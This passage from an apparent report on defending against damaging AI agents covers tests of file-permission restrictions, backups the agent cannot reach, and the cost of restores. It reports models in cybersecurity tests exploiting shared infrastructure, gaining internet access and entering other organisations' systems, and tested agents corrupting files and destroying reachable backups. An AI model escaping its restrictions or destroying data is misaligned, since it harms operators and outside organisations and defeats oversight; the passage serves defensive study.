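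Restrictions are harder to set when the agent needs to change the same files that an attack would damage. Chen and colleagues tested six ways of changing an agent's main memory file. Read-only permissions blocked three or four of them, depending on who owned the file. Three stronger Linux controls blocked all six, but also rejected an update that the operator had approved. The researchers suggest making such updates a separate decision, for example by having a trusted program apply them. Their tests covered only one file, but restricting an agent authorised to reorganise an entire archive would be similarly difficult.

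Some agents have got past their restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes how models running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity tests exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. Stolen credentials can also defeat restrictions. According to Сизов, someone had obtained the login details for the victim's database in an earlier compromise and supplied them for the JadePuffer attack.

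### Backups the agent cannot reach

Backups can limit the damage from undetected encryption or deletion. Chen and colleagues tested backups of an agent's files in protected storage that the agent could not reach and in storage under the agent's own user account. In each case, they tried one attack that corrupted the files and another that also tried to destroy the backups.

| Backup storage | Attack | Result |
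|---|---|---|
| Protected | Corrupted files | Files restored |
| Agent's account | Corrupted files | Files restored |
| Protected | Corrupted files and targeted backups | Files restored |
| Agent's account | Corrupted files and targeted backups | Backups lost, restoration failed |

When the agent attacked the backups, only those it could not reach survived. In a further test with protected storage, the researchers recovered from all eight attacks, and every restored file worked and was identical to the original.

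Backups that the agent cannot reach help against all three kinds of agent, because they work even if the agent's activity looks normal. PocketOS lost its backups because they were on the same volume as the live database. After the 48,000 files were deleted, Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backups, according to SC Media UK.

Restoring a backup also erases legitimate changes made since the backup. In each successful test in the table, it erased the one legitimate update the researchers had added after taking the backup. To estimate how many changes a restore would usually erase, they examined 236 normal sessions. An agent changed an average of 0.15 stored items per coding session and 2.09 per system operations session. These figures cover only the agent's stored items, not the documents or databases that a bulk operation might damage. The tests also don't show how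 long it would take to restore terabytes of data.

Someone also has to choose which backup to restore. Restoring an older copy loses more legitimate work, but a recent one may already contain the damage. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026) notes that ransomware can corrupt backups before anyone notices the attack. It cites guidance from the US and UK cybersecurity agencies that recommends offline backups, regular tests and scans, and a clean system to restore to.
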